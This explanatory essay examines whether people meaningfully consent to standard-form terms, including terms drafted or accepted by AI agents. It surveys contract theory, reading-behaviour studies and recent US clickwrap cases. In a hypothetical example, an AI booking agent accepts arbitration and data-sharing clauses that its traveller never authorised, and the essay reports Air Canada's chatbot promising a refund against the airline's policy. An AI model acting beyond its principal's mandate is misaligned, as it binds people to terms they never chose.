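# Meaningful consent when people accept terms set or negotiated by AI systems

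## What does it mean to consent to terms, and where does AI come in?

A contract is an agreement that a court will enforce. On the usual account, people are bound by a contract because they consented to it, which distinguishes it from a tax or a fine. Most modern contracts fit this account poorly. The seller writes the terms in advance, offers the same ones to every customer and refuses to bargain. Lawyers call these standard-form terms, or boilerplate. The customer signs or clicks, almost always without reading them, and courts usually enforce them anyway.

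AI systems now draft terms, talk to customers on a company's behalf, and accept terms on a customer's behalf. A contract can therefore be formed without any person on either side reading it. Whether anyone consented to such a contract depends on how much a person must know and want before an agreement counts, a question that was already disputed before AI was involved.

### Offer, acceptance and outward signs

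A contract ordinarily forms when one party makes an offer and the other accepts it. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential 1981 summary of American law, requires only "a manifestation of mutual assent" to an exchange, as the casebook chapter *Contract Formation* explains. The word "manifestation" reflects the objective theory of contract, under which a party's words and conduct mean what a reasonable observer would take them to mean, regardless of any private reservations.

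American law students learn this from *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case. Over drinks, Zehmer signed a paper agreeing to sell Lucy his farm, and later said he had been joking. The court held him to the sale. The rule is useful because anyone who regrets a deal has a motive to misremember what they meant by it. Hoffman, who teaches contract law, points out in the commentary *Agentic...Zombies?* that Lucy also had to believe the deal was real, a detail that short summaries tend to omit. So the case does take account of what people think, though courts and textbooks often cite it as if it didn't.

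A click on "I agree" fits the objective theory easily. *Standard-Form Contracting in the Electronic Age* (Hillman and Rachlinski, 2002) describes the same thing on paper. A clerk hands a long printed form full of legal language to a customer who is in a hurry and knows, correctly, that the clerk has no power to change it. Hillman and Rachlinski say standard forms probably make up 99 percent of paper contracts, but that figure comes from a single earlier article and is safest read as "nearly all". They argue that the internet changed less than people supposed. Online sellers have some new ways to exploit customers, but they still know more than their customers do, and people who didn't read the paper form don't read the web page either.

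### Where AI enters the deal

A company may have a language model write its terms or adjust them for each customer. The process looks familiar to the customer, who still sees a text and clicks a button to accept it. But no one at the company may have thought about what the clauses do.

A company may also let an AI system speak and bargain for it. Air Canada's customer-service chatbot promised a passenger a refund that the airline's published policy ruled out. As Hoffman recounts, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and made the airline pay. A commentary from the University of Ottawa contrasts bargaining software with a vending machine, whose owner fixes the offer in advance and posts it on the front. People who deploy a bargaining bot do not know when it will make an offer or on what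 terms, so the commentary doubts that they are "offerors" in any familiar sense.

In the remaining arrangement, the AI acts for the customer and accepts terms on their behalf. Such a system is called an AI agent, and the person it acts for is its principal. In *Humans, Computers, and Binding Commitment*, the law professor Margaret Radin (2000) gave an early warning that the word "agent" obscures a difference between people and software. Human agency means the freedom to choose, which consent requires, while the electronic agents of that time carried out a program. Today's agents choose among sellers and products in ways that no programmer specified. This makes the word more natural and her warning harder to apply, but the software's consent still doesn't matter for its own sake.

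Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?*, distinguishes four levels of delegation to an AI agent. At the lowest level, the agent fills a shopping cart and a human approves the purchase. At the second, the agent handles small routine tasks such as renewing a subscription. At the third, it makes purchases under a permission that the seller can verify, and at the fourth it completes a whole chain of actions in which it compares, books, pays and forwards the invoice. Travel companies are building for the higher levels. Mouttotos, in *A Requiem for the “Illusion” of Consent in Consumer Contracts?*, describes planned travel assistants that hold the customer's credit card and make the bookings.

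In one example, a traveller tells an AI agent to book a holiday for under $3,000 and gives no other instruction. The agent compares packages, picks one within the budget and completes the checkout, which the traveller never sees. In doing so, it accepts a non-refundable fare, agrees that any dispute will go to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and allows the seller to share the traveller's personal data with other companies.

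PYMNTS observes in its trade-press article *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) that a customer who approves a budget for an AI agent has not approved every choice the agent makes within it. The law firm FBT Gibbons lists a non-refundable fare that the user never reviewed among the disputes it expects to matter most, because they are so ordinary. If the seller also generated its terms with a language model and nobody there checked the result, no human has read the contract.

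### What valid consent requires

Moral philosophers require more for consent than contract law does. The philosophy paper *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* describes consent as permission for something that would otherwise violate a person's rights, such as a dentist pulling their tooth or a broker selling their shares. The person must be capable of making their own decisions and must give the permission voluntarily, but most philosophers think consent requires more than this.

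Medical ethics has the most settled list of what else consent requires, because doctors need consent every day for acts that would be assaults without it. The doctor must disclose the facts that matter to the decision. The patient must understand them, be free of coercion and manipulation, and be competent, meaning able to take in the information and weigh it. These four conditions (disclosure, understanding, voluntariness and competence) are a demanding standard for buying a plane ticket, but they are still useful because they distinguish elements of consent that a single click combines.

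A click comes closest to meeting the condition of disclosure, at least on paper, because the seller put the terms behind a link that the customer could have opened. For competence, the seller assumes that the customer is an adult of ordinary ability, and is usually right. The condition of voluntariness is only partly met. Nobody forced the customer, who could have closed the page, but if every airline attaches much the same clauses, the customer can't avoid them by choosing another airline. The click fails the condition of understanding outright, because it looks the same whether the customer has studied every clause or read nothing.

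When an AI agent handles the checkout, the seller discloses the terms to software. The agent may well parse the arbitration clause better than the traveller would have, but the traveller understands no more than before unless the agent passes on what it found. Competence and voluntariness now have to be judged at the earlier moment when the traveller gave the instruction, and that instruction was about money. According to FBT Gibbons, the standard defence to complaints about unread terms, that customers had a meaningful opportunity to review them and went ahead, is weaker when the customer was never at the page where the terms appeared. The firm still expects courts to be reluctant to throw out standard terms wholesale on that ground.

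A client can validly authorise a broker to sell shares without approving each sale, as long as the client understands what sort of decision they are handing over. By the same reasoning, the traveller could consent in advance to an agent's choices. The difficulty is that the traveller's instruction, "under $3,000", limits the price but doesn't cover refunds, courts or personal data.

### What a person agrees to in unread terms

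Contract scholars have had a long time to think about customers who do not read, and they disagree about almost everything except the fact. Ching (2024), in *What We Consent to When We Consent to Form Contracts*, places their answers on a range. At one end people consent to everything but the radically unexpected, and at the other to nothing but what they specifically negotiated. (Ching's own proposal is that they consent to pay the market price.)

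The American legal scholar Karl Llewellyn set out the best-known middle position in *The Common Law Tradition* (1960). In his view, customers specifically agree to the kind of transaction and to the few terms they discussed, such as the price. They also give a "blanket assent" to the rest of the form's terms, provided those terms are not unreasonable or indecent and do not undercut the ones they discussed. Hillman and Rachlinski think this idea, together with courts' power to strike down grossly unfair terms, works as well online as on paper.

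Blanket assent fairly clearly covers the holiday's non-refundable fare, since many cheap tickets have that condition. Whether it also covers arbitration and data sharing is less clear, because people disagree about which of those terms are reasonable. The test depends on what a term does, so it applies equally whether a lawyer or a language model wrote the term. The case for enforcing ordinary terms does depend on who wrote them, though. Hillman and Rachlinski defend enforcement partly by arguing that businesses know better than courts how to allocate the risks of a sale. They also report Llewellyn's view that common-law judges are badly placed to tell efficient terms from exploitative ones. A seller that never read its own terms has a weak claim to deference from courts, but judges are still no better placed to assess those terms.

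Randy Barnett, another law professor, goes further in defending standard form contracts. In *Consenting to Form Contracts* (2002), he argues that hostility to them rests on a mistake about what a contract is. If a contract were a bundle of promises, a customer who had not read the terms could hardly have promised to keep them. Barnett argues that a contract rests instead on a manifested intention to be legally bound, and that a person can intend to be bound without knowing the details. His example is someone who tells a dear friend to write down a request and seal it in an envelope, and commits to doing whatever it says. Barnett accepts that courts may look harder at some form terms than at negotiated ones, but he endorses *Carnival Cruise Lines v. Shute*, in which the US Supreme Court enforced a clause on a cruise ticket fixing where passengers could sue.

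Barnett's account extends easily to AI agents. The traveller knew that booking a holiday involves accepting terms and told the agent to book one, which showed an intention to be bound by terms the traveller had not seen. Nobody at the company had read the terms either, but that doesn't change what the traveller intended. The envelope analogy fits less well than it first appears, because the person who commits in Barnett's story picked the friend and has reasons to trust them, while the traveller picked neither the seller nor the terms.

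In *Zombies, AI, and the “Objective” Theory of Contracts*, James Toomey (2026) argues that AI exposes a flaw in any theory of contract that considers only outward signs of agreement. If one language model offered a thousand widgets for $1,000 and another accepted, with no person behind either, a reasonable observer would see an agreement. Toomey argues that enforcing it would be pointless, because every good reason for enforcing contracts ultimately refers to what goes on in people's minds. Toomey therefore reads the objective theory as a rule of evidence, under which outward signs matter because they are the best available proof of what people actually agreed to.

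Hoffman accepts much of this but doubts that it settles the cases that will reach a court. In practice, people authorise an agent without authorising the particular transaction, and suppliers ship goods in reliance on the result. If "my agent did it" were a complete defence, businesses would deploy agents recklessly and disown the bad deals. Hoffman also points out that statutes in nearly every American state let electronic agents form contracts that no individual reviewed, though how far such contracts bind consumers is a further question. Toomey's reading still helps with the holiday. The agent's click is good evidence that the traveller wanted a trip at that price, but very poor evidence of any view about arbitration.

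Radin rejects the idea that people consent to terms they have not read. Her 2013 book *Boilerplate* contrasts two worlds, which Feldman (2014) summarises and then attacks in *Mutual Assent, Normative Degradation, and Mass Market Standard Form Contracts*. In World A, two parties bargain and each freely chooses the deal. In World B, the world of boilerplate, people enter contracts without knowing it or without being able to do anything about it. Radin calls these "purported contracts". Ben-Shahar, who takes the other side in his review *Regulation Through Boilerplate*, bluntly describes her position as the view that fine print deserves the legal status of junk mail.

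Radin argues that automation makes things worse. In *The Deformation of Contract in the Information Society*, Radin (2017) lists seven features of the contracts that traditional theory can justify. One is that both parties understand and freely consent to the same exchange, although they need not consent separately to every clause. She compares the doctrines that stretch "agreement" to cover unread terms to the extra circles that ancient astronomers added to save an earth-centred model of the heavens. Traditional theory fits worst with what she calls "machine rule", where computers shift rights between people with no human involved at the time. The holiday example is not quite machine rule, since a person started the agent, and Radin admits that nobody knows how remote human involvement can be before the result stops being a contract. As early as 2000, she had identified a likely response,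 in which lawyers could decide that anyone who runs a program capable of accepting terms has "consented" to whatever it accepts, foreseeable or not. In her view, that would remove the problem only by weakening the meaning of "consent".

Radin's critics reply that contract law never required the kind of consent she finds missing. Feldman accuses her of reviving a discredited subjective theory and argues that courts already have adequate tools against unfair forms. Barnes, in *Form Contract Consent and the Doctrinal Ordinariness of Limited Awareness*, holds that contract law ordinarily binds people to things they were only dimly aware of. These replies are strong as descriptions of doctrine but weaker against Radin's main point, which doctrine alone cannot answer. She concedes that courts treat boilerplate as a valid way to make a contract, but argues that the usual justification for enforcing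 contracts does not apply to it.

Nancy Kim, also a law professor, uses a standard for consent that varies from term to term. In *Relative Consent and Contract Law*, Kim (2017) breaks consent into an outward act, voluntariness and knowledge, all of which are matters of degree. How much of each a person needs depends on what is at stake. In *What Does It Mean to Consent?*, a set of slides based on her later book, Kim ranks threats to a person's autonomy, with harm to body or mind at the top, waivers of rights in the middle and restrictions on property at the bottom. If someone clicked to accept but without enough knowledge or voluntariness for the stakes, she calls the consent "defective". A court or regulator, rather than the seller, would then decide the terms.

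By this standard, the three clauses in the holiday booking need different levels of consent. The non-refundable fare puts only money at risk, so modest consent is enough. The arbitration clause gives up access to a court. Kim (2025), in *Consent and Dispute Resolution Clauses*, notes that the law lets parties change the default rules for disputes out of respect for individual autonomy, so a clause that nobody chose has little justification. For data sharing, Kim points to the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, which requires consent that is freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. A company covered by that law may not bury the request among other matters or treat a pre-ticked box as consent. An agent that accepts everything at once at checkout would struggle to meet that standard for a traveller who had never mentioned data. Whether anyone at the company read the terms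 matters to Kim's test only as a sign of how little the seller could have explained.

A weakness of a sliding scale is that people may disagree about where a case falls on it. Zacks (2020), in *Contract Consentability*, admires Kim's framework but expects different people to reach different results with it. He also worries about the consequences of finding that consent falls short. His example is a high-interest car loan on which half the borrowers default and lose the car, while the other half end up owning one. Nobody can tell in advance which borrowers will default, so a ban takes the chance of ownership away from everyone. The stakes in a holiday booking are lower, but stricter consent requirements can take away a benefit there too. If the agent had to get approval for every clause, the traveller would know about the arbitration and the data sharing, but would also be doing much of the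 work that the agent was supposed to take over.

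## Do people read and understand the terms they accept?

Llewellyn, Barnett and Radin disagree about what unread terms do to consent, but all three assume that customers do not read them. For a long time, the evidence for this was mostly anecdotal. The software company PC Pitstop hid a prize offer in its licence agreement, and it took four months for a user to notice it and claim $1,000, as Ayres and Schwartz (2014) recount in *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law*. Since then, researchers have tracked what shoppers click on, timed how long they look at a page and tested what they remember.

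A customer may never open the terms, open them without reading them, read them without understanding them, or understand them and accept anyway. These cases call for different remedies. A more prominent link can only help people who would read the terms if they found them, and plain language can only help people who try to read them. Neither helps much when someone understands a clause and dislikes it but has nowhere else to buy.

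### Opening the terms

In the best-known study, *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 online software companies and found that only one or two of every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the licence agreement. Their 2009 draft reported the same result for 45,091 households and 66 companies.

A research company had recruited a panel of American households that agreed to let a program record every web page they visited. In the draft, the researchers used the panel's records for January 2007. They counted a shopper as having opened a licence if the page stayed up for at least one second, a generous threshold. They tried several definitions of "shopper", from anyone who viewed two pages to people who had started to pay, and the result hardly changed. Of the 3,534 visitors who reached the checkout, six had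 opened the licence.

The draft left out companies that made buyers click "I agree" during checkout, so it shows who looks for terms without being prompted. *Will Increased Disclosure Help?* (Marotta-Wurgler, 2011) tested whether a prompt makes a difference. The American Law Institute, which drafts model legal rules, had recently recommended that software sellers put the licence next to an "I agree" button, partly in the hope that more people would read it. Marotta-Wurgler tracked 47,399 households' visits to 81 software retailers and compared licences that required a click with those behind a link. Requiring a click raised the share of shoppers who viewed the licence by about 0.36 percentage points, or fewer than four extra shoppers per thousand.

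The European Commission's *Study on consumers' attitudes towards Terms and Conditions (T&Cs)* (2016) had 1,000 people in each of 12 member states go through a staged purchase in an online store. When they had to open a separate link to see the terms, 9.4 percent read at least part of them. When they had to scroll through the terms to continue, 77.9 percent said they had read at least part. A note stating how long the terms would take to read raised the share who opened the link from 9.4 to 19.8 percent. The scrolling figure is self-reported, and "at least part" could mean a single heading. Still, the experiments suggest that people look at more of the text when it is put in front of them than when they have to click to see it.

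People may overstate how often they read privacy policies. In a 2019 Pew report, 65 percent of Americans over 50 said they read them. For *Older Adults and “the Biggest Lie on the Internet”*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022) invited 500 people aged 50 and over to join a fictitious social network called NameDrop, and 77.6 percent agreed to the privacy policy without opening it. When they ran the same experiment on 543 undergraduates for an earlier paper, *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), 74 percent skipped the policy.

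### Reading what is on the screen

People who open a document may not read it. In the 2009 draft, the few software shoppers who opened a licence spent a median of 29 seconds on it. The licences averaged 2,277 words, which would take an ordinary adult eight to ten minutes to read.

NameDrop's terms of service appeared on screen automatically. Reading them should have taken 15 to 17 minutes, but students spent an average of 51 seconds, with a median of 14 seconds. Under the terms, NameDrop would share data with the US National Security Agency and with employers, and users would give up their first-born child as payment. Ninety-eight percent of the students missed these clauses, and 93 percent accepted the terms. In the version for older adults, the payment was a kidney or other "redundant organ", and 83.4 percent accepted.

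The reading times are better evidence of whether participants read the terms than the acceptances are. The older participants believed they were reviewing a site before its launch and could delete the account afterwards, so they had little to lose by accepting. Someone who noticed the kidney clause could also have accepted it because they reasoned, correctly, that no court would enforce it.

The length of the terms is a major reason many people don't read them. *Designing for Understanding* (2026), a study of consent screens, cites an analysis in which the terms of social media services averaged more than 6,000 words and required the reading level of an American high school junior (age 16 or 17). Reading 6,000 words takes 24 minutes at 250 words a minute. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) cites work by Amos and colleagues (2021), which found that privacy policies have become longer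 and harder to read over more than 20 years.

The two NameDrop documents in the older-adult study, which the researchers adapted from LinkedIn's, total 12,468 words and take about 50 minutes to read. Someone who joined one such service every week and read everything would spend about 43 hours a year on it, not counting updates. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, drawing on McDonald and Cranor (2008) among others, call this an impossible burden to place on individuals.

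People also give reasons other than length for not reading terms. In *Blind Consent?*, Plaut and Bartlett (2011) asked 182 American undergraduates about the agreements they click through online. More than 80 percent said they usually read nothing, or nothing beyond headings. Nearly a third of the non-readers said the agreements were too long, about 30 percent said they all say the same thing, and almost a fifth said they had no choice but to accept. Very few complained that the language was incomprehensible, although people who had not been to college might have answered differently.

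Plaut and Bartlett then tested whether changing these beliefs would change behaviour. They built a music website and asked students to register, supposedly to test how easy it was to use. Just before the agreement appeared, each student saw one of six notes. Among students who got the long agreement, a note saying that its terms differed from other companies' terms added about 62 seconds of reading time. A note saying that users could modify the terms added 24 seconds, and one saying that the terms were relevant to them added 14. Telling students that most people read the agreement carefully made no reliable difference.

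People seem to skip terms largely because they expect to learn nothing they could use. They are usually right, and this suits sellers who would rather customers didn't read the terms. Blasie (2024) reports in *The Duty to Make Contracts Understandable* that when the telephone company AT&T added a mandatory arbitration clause to its contract, it tested the envelope, cover letter and contract to make sure that customers would not read the clause.

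### Understanding what they read

Most studies cannot show how much reading a contract helps customers understand it, because a participant who fails a quiz about a long contract may have misunderstood it or may never have reached the relevant page. *Read But Not Understood?*, a Virginia Law Review article, describes a way to separate these two explanations. The researchers surveyed about 2,500 American homeowners who had been involved in buying or renewing home insurance. All of them judged whether a typical policy would cover various losses. Some saw only a description of the loss, while others also saw the relevant passage from the most common US policy template.

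Seeing the policy language often made people less accurate, although the researchers had expected it to help. In three of the seven scenarios, people who saw it were less accurate than people who were guessing, by roughly 18 to 33 percentage points. It improved accuracy in three others, by about 13 to 34 points, and made no significant difference in one. Depending on the scenario, between 20 and 72 percent of those who saw the policy language answered correctly. People who saw it were also more confident than those who had not.

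The most likely explanation, which the researchers call speculative, is how insurers write policies. A provision grants broad coverage, then removes some of it through exclusions further down. A homeowner who stops reading at the grant can feel well informed while wrongly believing that an excluded loss is covered. Insurance policies use this structure more than most contracts, so the result may not apply to others, such as streaming subscriptions. Even specialists can miss coverage issues. When the researchers, who specialise in the subject, checked their own answers with AI systems, OpenAI's o3 model identified issues in one scenario that they had not at first noticed.

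People seem to understand shorter terms better. In the music-site experiment, some students got the full agreement and others got a bullet-point summary with a link to the rest. Students with the summary scored 69.3 percent on a quiz about the terms, compared with 57.2 percent for those with the full version. Guessing alone would have scored about 43 percent. The notes that made students spend longer on the full agreement barely improved their scores. The European Commission also found that people understood short, simple terms better, and 26.5 percent reported reading them in full, compared with 10.5 percent for long and complex ones.

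Evidence is mixed on whether simplifying terms helps people understand them. *Read But Not Understood?* cites an experiment by Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016) in which rewriting privacy disclosures according to best practice had no significant effect on comprehension. People's own reports of their understanding are also an unreliable test. In *Signed, Sealed,... Confused* (Soneji, Panda and colleagues, 2025), most users reported understanding plain summaries of website policies. But the iTunes users in Plaut and Bartlett's survey rated their knowledge of such agreements near the middle of the scale, and on average answered two out of six questions about iTunes' own terms correctly. Those who said they read such agreements did no better than the rest.

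*Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (Ma, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to help people understand a privacy policy. Each of 293 parents saw the policy of a children's learning app in one of six designs. The simplest was plain text. Others highlighted the key terms, explained them in everyday language beside the text, or divided the policy into sections with a minimum of five seconds on each. One design followed the full policy with seven illustrated slides that repeated the main points. Every parent then took a six-question quiz and needed at least five correct answers to pass.

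Parents shown the slides did best, but only 41.7 percent of them passed the quiz at the first attempt. No design beat plain text by a statistically reliable margin, perhaps partly because each group had only around 50 people. In three designs, parents who failed had to review the material and retake the quiz, and 66.4 percent of them improved. A second look with a specific question in mind may well help more than a better layout, but ordinary online shops don't make customers retake a quiz on their terms.

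Scholars also disagree about whether a lack of understanding matters in its own right. Most worry about it because it lets sellers get away with bad terms. Blasie imagines a world in which every term is fair and every customer reads all of them but understands none. He argues that contract law should still treat this as a problem, because the opportunity to read presupposes the ability to understand. American legislatures and regulators have passed more than 500 plain-language laws, most of which he considers ineffective.

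### Acting on what they understood

*Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* (Marotta-Wurgler, 2012) found that software shoppers who opened the licence were equally likely to buy whether it was balanced or heavily one-sided. Consent involves a decision, so one would expect people who learn about a bad term to refuse it more often. But many of these "readers" probably never found out which kind of licence they had, given how briefly shoppers looked at licences in the earlier data.

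In the three designs of the learning-app experiment that let parents consent whatever their quiz score, 97.3 percent of those who failed accepted the policy, even though the researchers had first shown them which answers were wrong and what the right answers were. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign of the gap between recorded agreement and demonstrated understanding, but better comprehension would not have changed many of these decisions. Perhaps the parents trusted the app or thought the data practices were normal, or perhaps they weren't very worried because the child's request was imaginary.

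Reading sometimes leads to refusal. Of the 240 music-site students in the final analysis, 13 declined the agreement. All 13 said they had read it, and ten had received the short version. Interviews afterwards suggested that the site's sharing of personal information had put them off. Quiz scores did not account for the link between reading and refusing. A person may need to notice only one objectionable term to refuse, without understanding the rest.

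Refusals disappeared when students could pay to change terms. Nine did so, five of them to stop the site from sharing their information. So few students had refused that the pattern is suggestive at best. But it fits what the non-readers in the survey said about having no choice, since knowing a term is more useful to someone who can do something about it.

### Terms that people misjudge

People can have correct beliefs about a contract without reading it. Most travellers who buy a very cheap ticket expect it to be non-refundable, and they are usually right. Ayres and Schwartz therefore argue that the law should stop trying to make people read everything and concentrate on what they call term optimism, where customers expect better terms than they get. Under their proposal, sellers would regularly survey customers to find out which terms customers misjudge. Sellers would have to give a prominent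 standard warning about terms that are worse than customers expect. All other terms would bind without special disclosure.

Arbitration is a good candidate for such a warning. *Read But Not Understood?* describes a 2015 study by Sovern and colleagues in which only a minority of respondents understood that an arbitration clause in the contract would keep them from taking a large dispute to court. Data sharing looks like another candidate. In Plaut and Bartlett's survey, 61 percent of the students said that click-through agreements do not authorise the vendor to collect and share information about them, but such agreements commonly do. In the holiday booking, the fare rule probably matches what the traveller expected, and the other two clauses probably don't. The proposal depends on honest surveys and a short list of warnings, because people wouldn't read a warning box that listed thirty surprising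 terms.

People can also underestimate their legal rights. Sellers sometimes include clauses that a court would refuse to enforce, and a customer who believes such a clause is binding may give up a right that the law protects. Plaut and Bartlett asked students how likely a court would be to enforce a click-through agreement against them. Students who did at least some reading put the chance at about 75 percent, and non-readers put it at 56 percent. These answers are only indirect evidence because they concern agreements in general, not void clauses.

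If readers do take clauses more literally, reading the contract after something has gone wrong could harm them. A customer who finds a clause that seems to permit what the seller did may drop a complaint that would have succeeded. Research on the psychology of this is still developing. *The Psychology of Misleadingness* (Wilkinson-Ryan, 2025) sets out a research agenda on how ordinary people think about deception in consumer deals, including deals where the seller misleads the customer and then disclaims the deception in writing.

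### Can a few readers protect everyone?

Economists argue that even if most buyers don't read the terms, sellers may improve them for everyone to keep the "informed minority" who do read and take their business elsewhere when the terms are bad. Schwartz and Wilde made this argument in 1979, and judges and scholars have used it ever since to resist regulation of standard terms.

Whether it works depends on how many readers there are. Take a seller who is thinking of adding a one-sided term. Let r be the share of buyers who read, g the seller's gain from the term on each buyer who does not read, and m the profit margin the seller loses on each reader who leaves. With N buyers, the term brings in (1 − r)·N·g and costs r·N·m. N cancels out, so the term is a bad idea for the seller only if

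r·m > (1 − r)·g, which is the same as m/g > (1 − r)/r.

If two buyers in a thousand read the terms, r is 0.002 and (1 − r)/r is 0.998/0.002, or 499. Readers will then deter a term only if the margin on a lost customer is more than 499 times the gain from the term per non-reader. If the seller of the $3,000 holiday makes $150 profit on each booking, readers will deter only terms that bring in less than about 30 cents per non-reader. The required ratio falls to 99 if one buyer in a hundred reads the terms, and to 4 if one in five does.

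Bakos and colleagues roughly estimated how many buyers must read the terms before a software seller gains by including product support. Companies typically charged 25 to 30 percent of a product's price for a year of support, so the researchers assumed that including it would cost the seller about 20 percent of the price. Because an extra copy of a program costs almost nothing to produce, a seller that leaves out support saves 20 percent of the price on each buyer who doesn't read the terms but loses a margin of 80 percent on each reader who leaves. The seller will therefore offer support only if more than 20 percent of buyers read the terms. In their data, about 0.1 percent did.

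Only six of the 3,534 visitors at the checkout read the terms, so readers could protect only terms that cost the seller less than 0.17 percent of the price, or about 11 cents on a $64 program, the median in the sample. The researchers acknowledge that a fairer clause on disputes might cost that little, but doubt that a seller would rewrite one for one customer in a thousand.

The inequality rests on several assumptions, and most of them flatter the argument:

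- The seller cannot tell readers from non-readers. A seller who could would simply offer the readers a better contract.
- Readers understand what they read. The insurance experiments found no statistically significant evidence that sophisticated or wealthier people judged coverage more accurately, so the readers may not be the experts the theory needs.
- Readers want the same things as everyone else. A reader who cares only about the right to copy software will do nothing for buyers who care about refunds.
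- Every reader who finds the bad term leaves. If only half do, the required ratio at r = 0.002 doubles to 998, and Marotta-Wurgler's software shoppers did not seem to leave at all.
- Customers who do not read never find out, and the seller pays no price later.

Defenders of the market object mainly to the last of these. A company with a reputation to protect may avoid harsh terms, because one angry customer can tell thousands of others. Facebook once changed its terms to keep its licence over material that users had deleted. Plaut and Bartlett recount that hardly anyone noticed until a consumer blog publicised the change, after which more than 38,000 users joined a protest group. One attentive reader with an audience can therefore influence a company more than the inequality allows. Fear of lawsuits may also restrain sellers, and repeat customers learn from experience how a company behaves.

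Sellers may also write harsh terms and apply them leniently. A strict no-refund clause lets a shop turn away people who abuse returns, while staff still refund everyone else. On this view, the text of a contract makes the deal look worse than it is.

Actual contracts give these replies some support. In a study of 647 software licences that Bakos and colleagues cite, nearly all were harsher on buyers than the law's default rules, but some offered buyers more than the legal minimum, so something other than readers must be holding sellers back. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) also found some surprisingly user-friendly terms in widely available AI tools, along with new variations on mandatory arbitration. Newman and Sawicki warn that such terms, which users seldom read or understand, can remove entire grounds for suing.

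Reviews are a weaker safeguard than one might expect. Bakos and colleagues checked whether shoppers were learning about licences from 25 popular consumer and technology sites instead of from the sellers. In 148,552 shopping sessions, only three people had looked at anything on those sites about licence terms. Sellers can also use their terms to suppress reviews. The licence for McAfee's antivirus software once barred customers from publishing reviews without permission, until the matter went to court in New York. Endorsements from consumer organisations may work better. In the European Commission's experiments, they generally made people more willing to trust a shop and buy from it, while the shop's own promise to be fair did not.

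Lenient enforcement mostly helps people who complain. A customer who believes the clause settles the matter has no reason to complain, and the seller has no reason to correct the mistake.

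## When does the law treat someone as having agreed?

American courts decide whether unread terms bind a customer mainly by how the company presented them, and less often by whether they are fair. European courts do more to control what the terms contain. European data protection law also has its own, stricter standard for consent, so a click can create a contract without authorising the use of someone's data.

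### The duty to read

American lawyers speak of a "duty to read" a contract before signing it. They mean that people who sign a contract cannot escape a term by showing that they never read it, though failing to read it is not itself wrong. In *Dahdah v. Rocket Mortgage, LLC* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, gives the example of a customer at a car dealer who signs a document headed "contract" without reading it. A court would probably hold the customer to its terms, because a reasonable observer would take the signature as acceptance.

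The same reasoning protects customers. If a company hides terms in a document that doesn't look like a contract, a reasonable observer wouldn't take the customer's conduct for acceptance, because nobody would have noticed an offer. Customers are therefore bound only if they had good reason to know that there were terms, though they need not have known what the terms said. A seller that lied about the document's contents usually can't rely on the duty to read either.

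### Buttons, boxes and links

Online contracts raise harder questions than paper ones. The terms can appear anywhere on a page, and the button that supposedly accepts them often has another purpose, such as creating an account. Most of the recent appeals are about arbitration. A customer sues, the company asks the court to send the dispute to an arbitrator under its terms, and the customer replies that they never agreed to those terms. The company then has to prove that the customer agreed.

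Lawyers sort the designs into four types, with ugly names:

- With a scrollwrap, the user must scroll through the full terms before clicking "I agree". Courts usually enforce these.
- With a clickwrap, the user clicks a box or button whose only purpose is to signal agreement, with the terms on the screen or behind a link. Courts routinely enforce these too.
- With a sign-in wrap, the page links to the terms and states that some other action, such as creating an account or placing an order, counts as agreement. Results vary.
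- With a browsewrap, the page has a link to the terms somewhere, and the company treats use of the site as acceptance. Courts usually refuse to enforce these unless the user knew about the terms.

The Ninth Circuit's *Godun v. JustAnswer LLC* (2025) sets out two conditions for agreement through a sign-in screen under California law. The page must give reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms, and the customer must do something that unambiguously shows assent to them. Courts judge the notice by its size, colour and position, and by whether the customer would expect the deal to have terms. Someone opening an account should expect them more than someone buying a pair of socks. For the customer's action to show assent, the page must also state that the action counts as agreement.

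The Ninth Circuit's *Chabolla v. ClassPass, Inc* (2025) shows how closely judges examine a page. In January 2020 Katherine Chabolla paid $39 for a month of gym classes, on a plan that renewed at $79. She went through three sign-up screens that mentioned terms:

- The first asked for her email address. The notice about terms was in small grey type, below a Facebook button that she had no reason to use.
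- The second asked for her name and stated that she agreed to the terms "by signing up", but the only button was labelled "Continue".
- The third took her card details. Its notice began "I agree", and its button was labelled "Redeem now".

ClassPass stopped charging a customer when the pandemic closed the gyms, and she sued when the charges resumed. Two of the three judges held that she had never agreed to arbitrate. They found that the notice on the first screen was too easy to miss, and that the notices on the other two screens did not make clear that clicking meant agreeing to the terms. The dissenting judge considered all three notices visible and noted that she had clicked three times and entered her credit card number.

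Judges also disagree about the rule itself. In *Godun*, people had paid JustAnswer up to $5 to ask an expert a question, then found they had been subscribed at $46 to $60 a month. Some had seen a pre-ticked box next to the words "I agree". The Ninth Circuit found no assent because the page didn't state that clicking "Connect now" meant accepting the terms. It added that it might have decided differently if the users had ticked the box themselves. The judge who wrote the opinion also wrote separately to call this rule a mistake. He argued that ordinary contract law infers assent from what people do and requires no "magic words", and that the federal appeals court in New York had rightly accepted an "I agree" notice that didn't explain the click.

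A small difference in layout can therefore decide a case. Michael Dahdah visited a mortgage comparison site and clicked buttons labelled "Calculate" and "Calculate your FREE results". Tiny print directly beneath the buttons said that clicking them meant consent to the terms, which were linked in blue. He later sued Rocket Mortgage over repeated sales calls. The Sixth Circuit sent him to arbitration but called the visibility of the notice a close question, on which trial judges in Michigan had already split. Three months later, in *Tejon v. Zeus Networks, LLC* (2026), the Eleventh Circuit applied Florida law and refused, with one judge dissenting, to enforce terms behind a small grey link below two large red buttons.

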